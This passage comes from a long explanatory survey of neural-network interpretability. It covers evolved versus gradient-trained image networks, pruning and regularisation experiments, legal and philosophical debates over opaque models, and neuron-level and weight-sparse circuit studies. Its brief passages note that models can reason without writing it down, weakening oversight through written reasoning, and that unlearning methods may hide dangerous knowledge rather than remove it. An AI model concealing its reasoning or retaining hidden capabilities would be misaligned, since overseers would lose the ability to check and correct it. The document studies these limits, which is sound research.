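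They therefore converted the network into a standard layered one. The conversion puts each unit in a layer after all the units it depends on. If a unit in layer 2 feeds one in layer 7, extra units that copy their input carry the value through layers 3 to 6. Connections that the evolved network lacks get a weight of 0. The layered network performs the same computation as the original, in a form that suits gradient descent.

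Next, they replaced the weights with random ones and trained the layered network for 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels of the skull. (They call this SGD, although each step used the whole image rather than a sample.) This time it worked, and the two skulls look identical. The evolved solution was one possible setting of the weights in this architecture, so gradient descent could in principle have found it, but it found a very different one.

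In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists through the later ones. Some units show the overall shape of the skull, and others show the eyes, the nose or the mouth. The whole network contains only 24 distinct patterns, and the remaining units are copies. In the trained network, the hidden units show irregular, finely detailed patches that do not resemble a skull. The two halves of the picture match only at the output, after 12 layers.

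The effects of sweeping a weight differ just as much. One weight in the evolved network opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, sweeping a weight distorts the picture and almost always breaks its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple swings the stem from side to side, whereas weights that change the size of the trained apple also alter its stem.

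These results are striking, but the evidence is visual. Kumar and colleagues chose which sweeps to print, trying to show both networks at their best while staying representative, and they published the full set. They did not count how many sweeps produced a meaningful change, or ask other people to predict what a weight would do. The three networks also come from a list of notable discoveries in a collection of almost 10,000 images. Huizinga's study makes it less likely that they are rare exceptions, but it cannot show how typical the skull network's tidiness is.

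### Checking the activation functions and the viewpoint

The mixture of activation functions is unusual for a trained network, so Kumar and colleagues also trained networks that use only ReLU, and the fracture remained. ReLU is the standard function in deep learning. It passes positive totals on unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Many hidden units of the ReLU skull network showed a recognisable skull covered in erratic fine detail, which cancelled out only at the end, like the grey spot in the strip of pixels.

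Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network might be well organised in a way that single units don't show, as in the recoded XOR network, where OR and AND were still present but mixed across both units. First, they recombined the patterns in each layer using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the patterns vary most. The result looked slightly tidier, but still far less tidy than the evolved network. They then changed several weights at once in random proportions, so that the outcome did not depend on treating single units as special. The evolved pictures still changed in an orderly, symmetric way, while the trained ones still lost their structure.

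Mixing cannot explain the trained network's missing symmetry, because adding or subtracting symmetric patterns always gives another symmetric pattern. If the units in a layer were only mixtures of symmetric features, they would all be symmetric, and in the trained network they are not. Mixing could still hide a neat separation between, say, the eyes and the mouth, and the two experiments are the only evidence on whether it does.

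### Putting a number on the sweeps

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, tried to measure what Kumar and colleagues had judged by eye. Their program adds 0.5 to one weight of a network, redraws the picture and uses a vision-language model (an AI model that takes both images and text) to check whether the new picture still shows the same object. It repeats this for each nonzero weight. Their "compositional score" is the share of these weights for which the model's answer was yes.

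The score has two weaknesses. A weight that hardly affects the picture passes the test, so a network can score well without any weight that opens a mouth or moves a stem. Also, under the prompt printed in the paper, the judge must decide whether the new picture shows a "meaningful semantic change", so "yes" there means roughly the opposite of what it means in the definition. The paper does not resolve this contradiction. Do and colleagues say the scores agree with their own impression of the hidden units, which gives some support to comparisons between networks but not to the exact values.

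They used the score, along with pictures of the hidden units, to test whether gradient descent can produce an organised network if it starts with better wiring. In one experiment they took the layered version of an evolved network and kept the weights that were exactly 0 or 1, which encode the wiring. They then randomised and retrained the rest. With suitable training settings, the hidden units became partly organised, and many were symmetric. But the result was fragile, and training never recovered the evolved network's organisation.

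In practice nobody has an evolved network to copy the wiring from, so the researchers also tried pruning, which removes parts of a trained network. Three standard methods (Lottery Ticket, Wanda and LLM-Pruner) all scored exactly 0 on the skull, the butterfly and the apple. This is surprising because it means that none of the hundreds of remaining weights passed the test.

Their own method, similarity-based pruning, looks for units that do nearly the same job:

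1. For each unit in a layer, it finds the unit with the most similar pattern, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns of the same shape and 0 for unrelated ones.
2. If the similarity is above a threshold, it removes one of the two at random. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of active units in the layer, so with 20 units it is only 0.05, and even a slight resemblance counts.
3. It retrains the remaining weights and repeats the process.

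This reduced the skull network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left hidden units with clear left-right symmetry. The scores were above 0 for all three pictures, with lows of 0.05 for the skull and 0.07 for the other two. Scores were higher with training algorithms that reached a lower error. When the standard methods pruned the skull network to a similar size, its hidden units did not become symmetric. So at least for these pictures, the symmetry depends more on which connections remain than on how many.

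The method also depends heavily on the number of layers. It worked on a skull network with 12 layers, but with 11 or 13 the organisation disappeared. The best depth was different for each picture. Do and colleagues estimate it from how well the picture compresses as a PNG file, since more complex pictures tend to need more layers. But they allow a margin of six layers either way, which is very wide if one layer can change the result, so a designer would still have to train and inspect networks of many depths.

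They also offer a mathematical explanation, which is that only a small share of the weight settings that fit a picture are well organised, and that this share shrinks as the network gets wider. This is plausible, but their numbers conflict, so the experiments are better evidence than the theory. For a picture made of two parts and a network with two layers of four units, their formula gives an upper limit of 4!/(2! × 4²) = 0.75 for this share, their table gives 0.047, and they argue in the text that the share approaches 1 at this size, which is the best one.

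### Training for regular hidden units

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the objective that gradient descent optimizes, rather than tidying the network afterwards by pruning. Joel Lehman and Stanley worked on both this study and the one on the skull.

The ordinary error for a picture depends only on the pixels. Sheppard and colleagues added a term for how irregular the hidden units are. To measure this, they train a second network, called a unified factored organizer or UFO, alongside the main one. The UFO is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input down to a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Here the input is the pattern of one hidden unit over the whole picture, and the UFO has to compress it to two numbers. A simple, regular pattern survives this much better than an irregular patchwork. The main network then minimises

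total loss = picture error + λ × rebuilding error,

where λ sets how much regularity counts. The program rescales every pattern to the same average and spread, so the main network cannot cheat by making its patterns fainter.

The UFO could also defeat the purpose of the method by adapting to the irregular patterns. To prevent this, it learns only from the parts of each pattern that it already rebuilds best, in this case a quarter of the pixels. The main network has to do the rest of the adapting. In a second version of the method, the UFO compresses a whole layer's activity at a single pixel instead of one unit's activity at all pixels.

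Both versions produced butterfly networks with more symmetric hidden units than those of an ordinary trained network. However, the results varied with the random starting weights, and both networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. In the version that compresses single units, many units ended up with nearly the same pattern. Each of those patterns is easy to look at, but the repetition does not fit the idea of representing each regularity once.

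### Grokking

Sheppard and colleagues also used grokking to test whether regular hidden units help a network learn. A network groks when it gets all its training examples right but performs badly on new ones for a long time, then rather suddenly gets the new ones right as well. It seems to memorise the answers first and learn the general method much later.

Their task was division modulo 97, in which the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is one more than 97 and so counts as 1. There are 9,312 such problems. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on half of them and tested it on the rest. In a typical run, it learned the training half in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. Neel Nanda and colleagues had shown in 2023 that the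 regular patterns behind this late improvement build up gradually, long before the test results improve. A training method that favours regular patterns might therefore make the improvement come sooner.

The table gives the median number of steps, over eight runs, before a network grokked. Weight decay is a common technique that keeps pulling all weights towards 0, and researchers already knew that it speeds up grokking. Attention weights determine how much the network uses each part of the problem.

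| What the UFO compresses | Steps with weight decay | Steps without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no UFO) | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| One attention weight, across problems | 8,000 | 11,000 (2 of 8 runs never grokked) |
| A layer's attention weights, for one problem | 13,000 | 16,000 |
| One hidden unit, across problems | 48,000 (1 of 8 runs never grokked) | 7 of 8 runs never grokked |
| A layer's hidden units, for one problem | 31,000 | 66,000 |

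The best version was about 12 times as fast with weight decay and 114 times as fast without it. These figures count training steps, and each step takes longer because a second network has to be trained too. Part of the gain seems to come from being forced through any narrow channel, although a trained one helps more. In the version that compresses a layer's attention weights, an untrained UFO with random weights still cut the time from 98,000 steps to 33,000.

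This is good evidence that pressure towards regularity can make a network generalise sooner, but weaker evidence about interpretability. A person can't always name a pattern that another network can compress to two numbers, and nobody in the grokking experiments had to explain or predict what the transformer would do.

*Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (Freeborn, 2026) gives a general account that fits these results. A deep network can fit the same data in many ways, and training usually finds a patchwork first. Once the predictions are good enough, there is little pressure to replace the patchwork with something unified. Freeborn thinks this typically happens only if training strongly favours simpler solutions and the subject contains a regularity the network can discover. Modular arithmetic with weight decay meets both conditions. The skull has an obvious regularity, its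 symmetry, but an error that depends only on the pixels doesn't reward the network for using it.

### What made the evolved networks different

Freeborn's account concerns trained networks and does not explain why the Picbreeder networks are so orderly. The Picbreeder networks differ from the trained ones in several ways at once.

Unusual activation functions cannot be the whole explanation, because the trained skull network had the same ones. They may still be necessary, since symmetry would be harder to represent in one place without any symmetric functions.

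The retraining experiment of Do and colleagues suggests that sparse wiring helps to some extent. But when Kumar and colleagues trained a network with the evolved wiring in its original form, it could not even learn the picture. Similarly, Towell and Shavlik found in the 1990s that the wiring of their rule-based networks brought no benefit without the accompanying weights.

NEAT starts with small networks and grows them gradually, which may help it settle basic features early. The bloated networks that Woolley and Stanley evolved suggest that this is not enough when there is a fixed target. However, the size of these networks is only weak evidence of fracture, because a large network can also be well organised.

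Kumar and colleagues mainly attribute the difference to the open-ended search, in which people followed whatever looked interesting. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, then something like a face, and later a skull. Each new feature built on the existing symmetry. Gradient descent optimized for the skull from the start, and it could reduce the error by improving the left and right sides separately.

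The breeding process may also have contributed. The 15 images on a Picbreeder page are randomly altered copies of their parents, so visitors were in effect looking at crude weight sweeps. If most changes ruined the picture, visitors had nothing worth choosing and the line died out. Networks that tolerated changes to their weights therefore had more descendants. Braun and colleagues showed for simple networks that such robustness forces the hidden activity to reflect the task. If selection for robustness is the main cause, then training a network to draw the skull by gradient descent while randomly disturbing its weights should also produce a tidier network, even with a fixed target and no people involved.

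### Picbreeder with AI agents

Picbreeder's users chose images without a fixed target, so the site's records alone cannot separate the effect of human choice from the effect of having no target. Earle and colleagues rebuilt the site and replaced the users with vision-language models, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, an agent started from a published image or a random one, chose parents for 20 generations and published the result. Most experiments ran for 2,000 sessions.

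According to *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a summary by Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, the agents had no target image and no explicit definition of progress. But their instructions told them to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects. This goal is much looser than copying one skull, though Picbreeder's visitors did not have even that.

The agents explored less widely than people, returning to the same images and often publishing many near-copies. On a measure of visual variety, their collection scored 0.614, about the same as random choices (0.612) and below the human collection (0.681). Giving the agents 1,000 different personalities raised their score to 0.665, and they scored slightly higher than people on a measure of variety in meaning. However, 10 to 20% of the images were then noisy patterns with nothing recognisable in them, which may have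 inflated the scores.

Earle and colleagues also examined the network behind one skull that the agents had evolved. When they varied its weights, the picture changed fairly smoothly and usually still looked like a skull, unlike the pictures from the trained network in the earlier study. But they found no weight that opened the mouth or closed an eye. The evidence comes from only one network, but it suggests that an orderly network does not depend entirely on human taste, while the cleanest separation of features might. The agents' skull was also cruder than the one humans had evolved, and Earle and colleagues note that comparing it with the trained skull does not separate the effects of NEAT, the wiring and the search method.

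### From one skull to a language model

Kumar and colleagues care about the skull mainly because they suspect that large language models are fractured too. They compare the whole picture to everything a language model can do, with each pixel as a question and its colour as the answer. By this analogy, a model can answer every question correctly and still be fractured inside.

As evidence from language models, Kumar and colleagues cite skills that work in one setting but not in another. In three attempts at each sum, GPT-3, from 2020, always added three pencils, two pens and four erasers correctly, but always gave ten for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. In 2025, an image generator from OpenAI could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. They infer that these models had separate mechanisms for what should have been one skill.

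That is one possible explanation, but a model could also have a single mechanism for adding that sometimes receives the wrong numbers because another part of the model has misread the sentence. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish these cases, even when a failure disappears. GPT-4 added up the animals correctly, but as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, it might have learned one general method or simply covered more cases with separate ones. Sheppard and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Researchers have found orderly geometric structures in language models for topics such as colours and the days of the week, which suggests unified representations of those topics. However, GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well when researchers reworded a prompt without changing its meaning. Studies of single neurons, discussed in the next section, bear on the same question.

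The skull network also differs from a language model in that it is trained on every pixel of a single picture, so it can memorise each side separately without penalty. A language model has to handle sentences it wasn't trained on, so it benefits more from reusing what it has learned. Kumar and colleagues wonder whether a network trained to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions, would eventually learn that skulls are symmetric.

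In a small experiment, Do and colleagues trained one network to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, with an extra input to select the picture, and then applied their pruning method. The organisation they had obtained for each picture separately did not appear at all, even though the skull and the butterfly are both symmetric and the network could have used the same symmetry for both. This may be because three unrelated pictures are very different from trillions of skulls, and because each of the three had worked best at a different depth.

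## Deep learning and the dispute over explaining or redesigning networks, from 2012

While people were breeding pictures on Picbreeder, networks trained by gradient descent became much larger and more useful. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, then at the University of Toronto, entered a network with about 60 million weights in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right category was missing from the network's top five choices for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the closest competitor.

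The network learned its own intermediate features from raw pixels, so the rule-extraction methods of the 1990s, which needed named inputs, were of little use. Minsky's complaint also applied to later language models, which grew to hundreds of billions of weights and were used by millions of people. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) still described what training produces as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

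### What people hold against opacity

A model can do well on every accuracy test and still contain a dangerous error. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, gives the best-known example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-learning program trained on the same data produced the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Sending them home because of the prediction would have put them in danger. The researchers decided against using the network, since it had probably learned the same pattern and they could not check what else it had learned.

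Caruana and colleagues then fitted a model that adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. It ranked patients slightly better (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.846) than a random forest, which is much less readable. Doctors could find the asthma term and remove it.

Another complaint is that people cannot contest a decision without knowing its grounds. Eric Loomis argued this before the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016 and lost. The judge who sentenced him had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker kept the calculation secret. Loomis's problem was secrecy, but a defendant given the weights of a large neural network would be hardly any better off.

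Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), listed scientific understanding among the reasons for wanting interpretable models, since an accurate prediction does not explain why something happens. Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), replied that such understanding usually depends less on a model's transparency than on independent evidence linking its patterns to the subject. A network that recognises skin cancer can help doctors understand a case because medical research already connects the look of a mole to the disease. An equally opaque network that sorts photographs of faces by sexual orientation explains very little, because no such research supports it.

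AI safety researchers worry about behaviour that nobody has thought to test for. Anthropic wrote in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) that opacity makes it hard to diagnose a model's failures, fix them and certify that the model is safe. In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues pointed out that people keep discovering abilities, some of them harmful, in large models long after training. They hoped that reverse engineering a model might reveal such problems in advance.

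Reading what a model writes about its reasoning used to be a partial substitute. Lindsey reports that this is becoming less reliable because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

### What European law requires

The law is mainly concerned with people's ability to contest decisions. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, anyone subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects can request "meaningful information about the logic involved" and demand that a human review the decision.

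A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract of about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", including which personal data it used and how. A complicated formula is not enough, but telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be. The ruling does not require companies to use interpretable models. However, the words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful to the model, and a post-hoc explanation may not be.

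The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to explanation in Article 86. It covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, even if a person makes the final decision. The organisation that uses the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for their users to interpret the output. Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for these systems, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, but it did not list Article 86 among the provisions to postpone.

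### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin thinks explaining a black box is the wrong goal for high-stakes decisions. Her paper, whose final version appeared in 2019, starts from the premise that post-hoc explanations are not faithful to the model. If an explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, she argues, users cannot tell which tenth, so they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

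This would matter less if black boxes were much more accurate. Rudin calls that belief a myth for data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or blood pressure. Her main example is a model for predicting whether people in Broward County, Florida, would be arrested again within two years. A program called CORELS produced the complete model:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
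2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which can use more than 130 pieces of information. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid independently reached a similar result in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). A linear model that used only age and number of previous convictions was correct about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS.

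Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such results. For many datasets, a large number of different models are almost equally accurate. The larger this set of models, the more likely it is to contain one that people can understand. She therefore proposes that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well.

These examples are convincing for the kind of data they use. But an accuracy of 65 to 67% suggests that the records contain little information about who will be arrested, and when there is little to learn, a complicated model has no advantage. The photographs in the 2012 contest contain far more to learn, and no one has written a short list of rules about pixels that classifies them nearly as accurately as a deep network does.

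To extend her approach to images, Rudin and her colleagues trained a network to identify birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. Each prediction comes with an explanation of the form "this looks like that", and the network's accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks. However, an ordinary convolutional network still calculates how similar two parts are. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that barely noticeable image compression can change these similarity scores sharply. Concept bottlenecks, another attempt to extend Rudin's approach to images, make a network pass all its information through named concepts.

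### Replies from medicine and philosophy

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argued that doctors already use treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century before anyone knew how it worked. Medical explanations have also often been wrong, and treatments that made sense in theory have harmed patients. London concluded that regulators should insist on careful evidence that a system works for a specific purpose, and should not require an explanation if doing so would make the system less accurate.

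In the pneumonia case, the prediction that patients with asthma would survive was correct on old patient records, so a test on more records of the same kind would have confirmed it. A clinical trial in which the model decided who went home could have exposed the danger, but only by putting patients at risk. Reading the model revealed the error without that risk. The comparison with aspirin therefore supports black boxes only if they, too, have to pass clinical trials.

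In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argued that interpretability has no clear meaning and that people want it only as a means to other ends, which they can often reach more directly. For example, one can check whether a model discriminates by examining its training data and comparing its results for different groups. Knowing the cause of an output also does not show that the output is justified. A person could follow every step of the CORELS list and still have no reason to think that a prediction based on someone's age is fair.

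Her argument works best when people know in advance what to look for. Comparing groups reveals discrimination only between the groups someone thought to compare, and nobody would have looked for a benefit of asthma. Her argument also offers little to a person contesting a single decision, since a system with good average results can still be wrong in that person's case.

### Reading ordinary networks

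Rudin's alternative is not available for language models, because no interpretable model comes close to what they can do. Mechanistic interpretability instead tries to reverse engineer the trained network by breaking it into parts that people can understand and working out how those parts interact. This still explains the network after training, but it describes the network's internal computation, which methods such as TREPAN ignored.

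Single neurons, the obvious parts to start with, looked for a long time like a poor choice. In 2023 Anthropic researchers wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in their study of a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable even by its most generous measure.

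Many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates the two terms, because superposition is only one possible cause of the polysemanticity that researchers observe.

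For example, two neurons can store three concepts whose directions are 120 degrees apart. Concept A is the pattern (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). The next layer reads a concept by multiplying each neuron's activity by the matching number in that concept's pattern and adding the products.

| Active concepts | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
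| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

If the next layer treats negative readings as 0, it perfectly recovers any concept that occurs alone. When A and B occur together, each comes out at half strength. The scheme therefore works well for concepts that rarely occur together, but neither neuron has a meaning of its own. With thousands of neurons, there is room for a great many directions that hardly interfere.

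If networks work this way, people need to find the directions before they can read anything. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to do this. It turns the activity x of a layer into a much longer list of features f, most of which are 0 at any moment, and then rebuilds x from them. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|,

where x̂ is the rebuilt activity and λ sets how strongly training favours features that are off. Anthropic researchers later applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that was then in commercial use.

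People who interpret a layer through a sparse autoencoder are reading an approximation of it. To estimate how much is lost, Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, considered what happens when the rebuilt activity is put back into the language model. The model's predictions usually became as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Some related tools can also misrepresent how a network reaches its answer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests one such tool, the cross-layer transcoder, on a small logical model with a known solution. The transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same outputs.

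### The return to single neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped establish the idea of superposition, argued that it was the wrong explanation for its best-known examples. One of these came from InceptionV1, an image network in which a car neuron seemed to spread its signal over several unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah had thought later neurons would recover the car signal from that combination, but on a second look, none did.

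Cammarata blames the unreadable last layer of InceptionV1 on the network's design and on weak tools. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons represented broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated ones.

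For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Many neurons that looked polysemantic had started by detecting one thing and then expanded to related things. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

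Cammarata admits that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. If a neuron that responds to "iy" and "do it yourself" has one job because a story connects them, a generous reader may find such a story for many neurons. Descriptions that make testable predictions are therefore stronger evidence.

Tigges and colleagues provided some of that evidence. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many subnetworks called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons to 0, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and gave it to another model. Using the description, that model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.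 Its simulations of a neuron's strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap, by contrast, studied what neurons contribute. In a transformer, every layer adds its results to a running total, and each neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by its current activity. They translated these vectors into words with the Jacobian lens, a method that averages over many texts how a small change at one layer affects the model's later output. Then they tested the translations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. Most outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved. Recalling a fact involved many neurons, which generally stood for concepts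 related to that fact.

The lens is imperfect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some of the texts in the average add a lot of noise, and their improved version works mostly by discarding those texts. The experiments that switch neurons off do not depend on the lens in the same way, so they are the more convincing part of the study.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that neurons can be used to trace whole computations, and that the resulting explanations can be as compact as those built from sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject.

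Neurons are also somewhat useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to detect harmful text. Neurons worked better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also helped show that most of the methods tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide it instead.

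### What readable neurons leave unexplained

The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for every token, by inneratom-ai's count, and someone who understood each of them would still need to work out how they combine. The neuron studies also cover only one kind of layer. Transformers have attention layers as well, which move information from one token to another.

The neurons may look clearer partly because the text is sorted before it reaches them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens by similarity without using the router, and neurons looked almost as selective on these groups as on the tokens the router sent them. This result may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends less on the token. But their figure of 92.2% leaves out one always-active expert. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active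 neurons kept under the same rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%.

Readable neurons also do not rule out the fractured representations that Kumar and colleagues found in their skull network. A model could have one readable neuron for adding pencils and another for adding chickens. The finding that neurons' outputs keep their meaning across layers counts against the worst kind of disorder. But Shone and Dunlap found that models recall a fact through several separate paths. It is still unknown whether these paths are useful backups or pieces of something the model should have learned once.

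For safety, the most important gap may be the choice of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replied to Cammarata and to Tigges and colleagues that people originally wanted interpretability to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description based on ordinary text can be accurate for that text and still miss what a neuron does in a rare and dangerous case.

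Anthropic's interpretability team has lowered its ambitions. For years it mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts. Lindsey writes that over the past year it has moved towards work that can help with safety soon, such as finding the causes of specific incidents and detecting misbehaviour that does not show in a model's written reasoning.

### Training networks with few connections

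In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) took the other option and changed how the network is trained. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of channels, the places in the running total where layers read and write their results. The OpenAI researchers forced most of the weights to be exactly 0, so each neuron could use only a few channels. They hoped this would make the network less likely to spread one concept over many channels.

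They trained the models on Python code. After every training step, the program kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to 0. It kept all the weights at first, then gradually kept fewer. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left.

They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, meaning the units and connections the model uses to do the task. In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. A program learns which units it can remove while the model still does the task well. It removes a unit by fixing it at its average activity, rather than at 0, so that the unit no longer carries information about the particular input.

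At the same prediction error on Python code, the circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, dense models. Part of this difference follows from the method. If ten units in a dense model each read from ten channels, there are 100 connections, whereas a sparse model might have ten. Having fewer connections makes the circuit easier to read but does not prove that it uses fewer concepts.

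The quotation mark circuit, with 12 units and nine connections, is small enough to describe completely. One channel shows that a quotation mark is present, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head (a part of the model that looks up earlier words) uses the first channel to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

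The researchers could test their understanding on a circuit for closing lists. The model must close either one bracket or two. It averages a bracket signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the result is high enough, instead of counting the open brackets. The example below uses invented numbers, including a threshold of 0.15, to show what follows from this method.

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Model closes |
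|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one (correct) |
| List inside a list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two (correct) |
| Simple list after a stray bracket in a comment | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two (wrong) |
| Long list inside a list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict both kinds of mistake before seeing them, and the model made them. The effect of long lists also appeared in dense models of similar ability. The successful predictions are much better evidence of understanding than a small number of connections.

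However, the researchers hand-picked three circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text, was only partly readable. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also did other jobs.

For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to 0 makes the circuits smaller but the model's predictions worse. Larger models improve this tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of equal ability, both for training and for use, so they do not expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

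### Do the circuits show what the model does?

Removing everything outside a circuit left the model's performance on the task intact, and removing only the circuit severely damaged it. These tests show that the circuit can do the task and that the model needs the circuit's units to do it well, but they do not quite show that the circuit works the same way when the rest of the model is present.

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not match the model's computations. This can happen because the method favors small circuits that do the task well, whether or not they work as the full model does. Gao and colleagues also say that fixing units at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger than for most, because the long lists caused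 errors in the whole model as well as in the extracted circuit.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked when each individual weight matters instead of studying circuits. Their program sets a weight to 0 and records where the model's predictions change most. A language model then proposes a short rule describing those places. To test the rule, the program restores the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it does not. If the rule is good, the first restoration removes most of the damage and the second removes little. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that always applies would not explain when the weight matters.

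For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight at those words removed all the damage, and restoring it everywhere else removed none. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed the test. The last column includes only weights that passed reliably over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text as the rule | New text | Reliably on new text |
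|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

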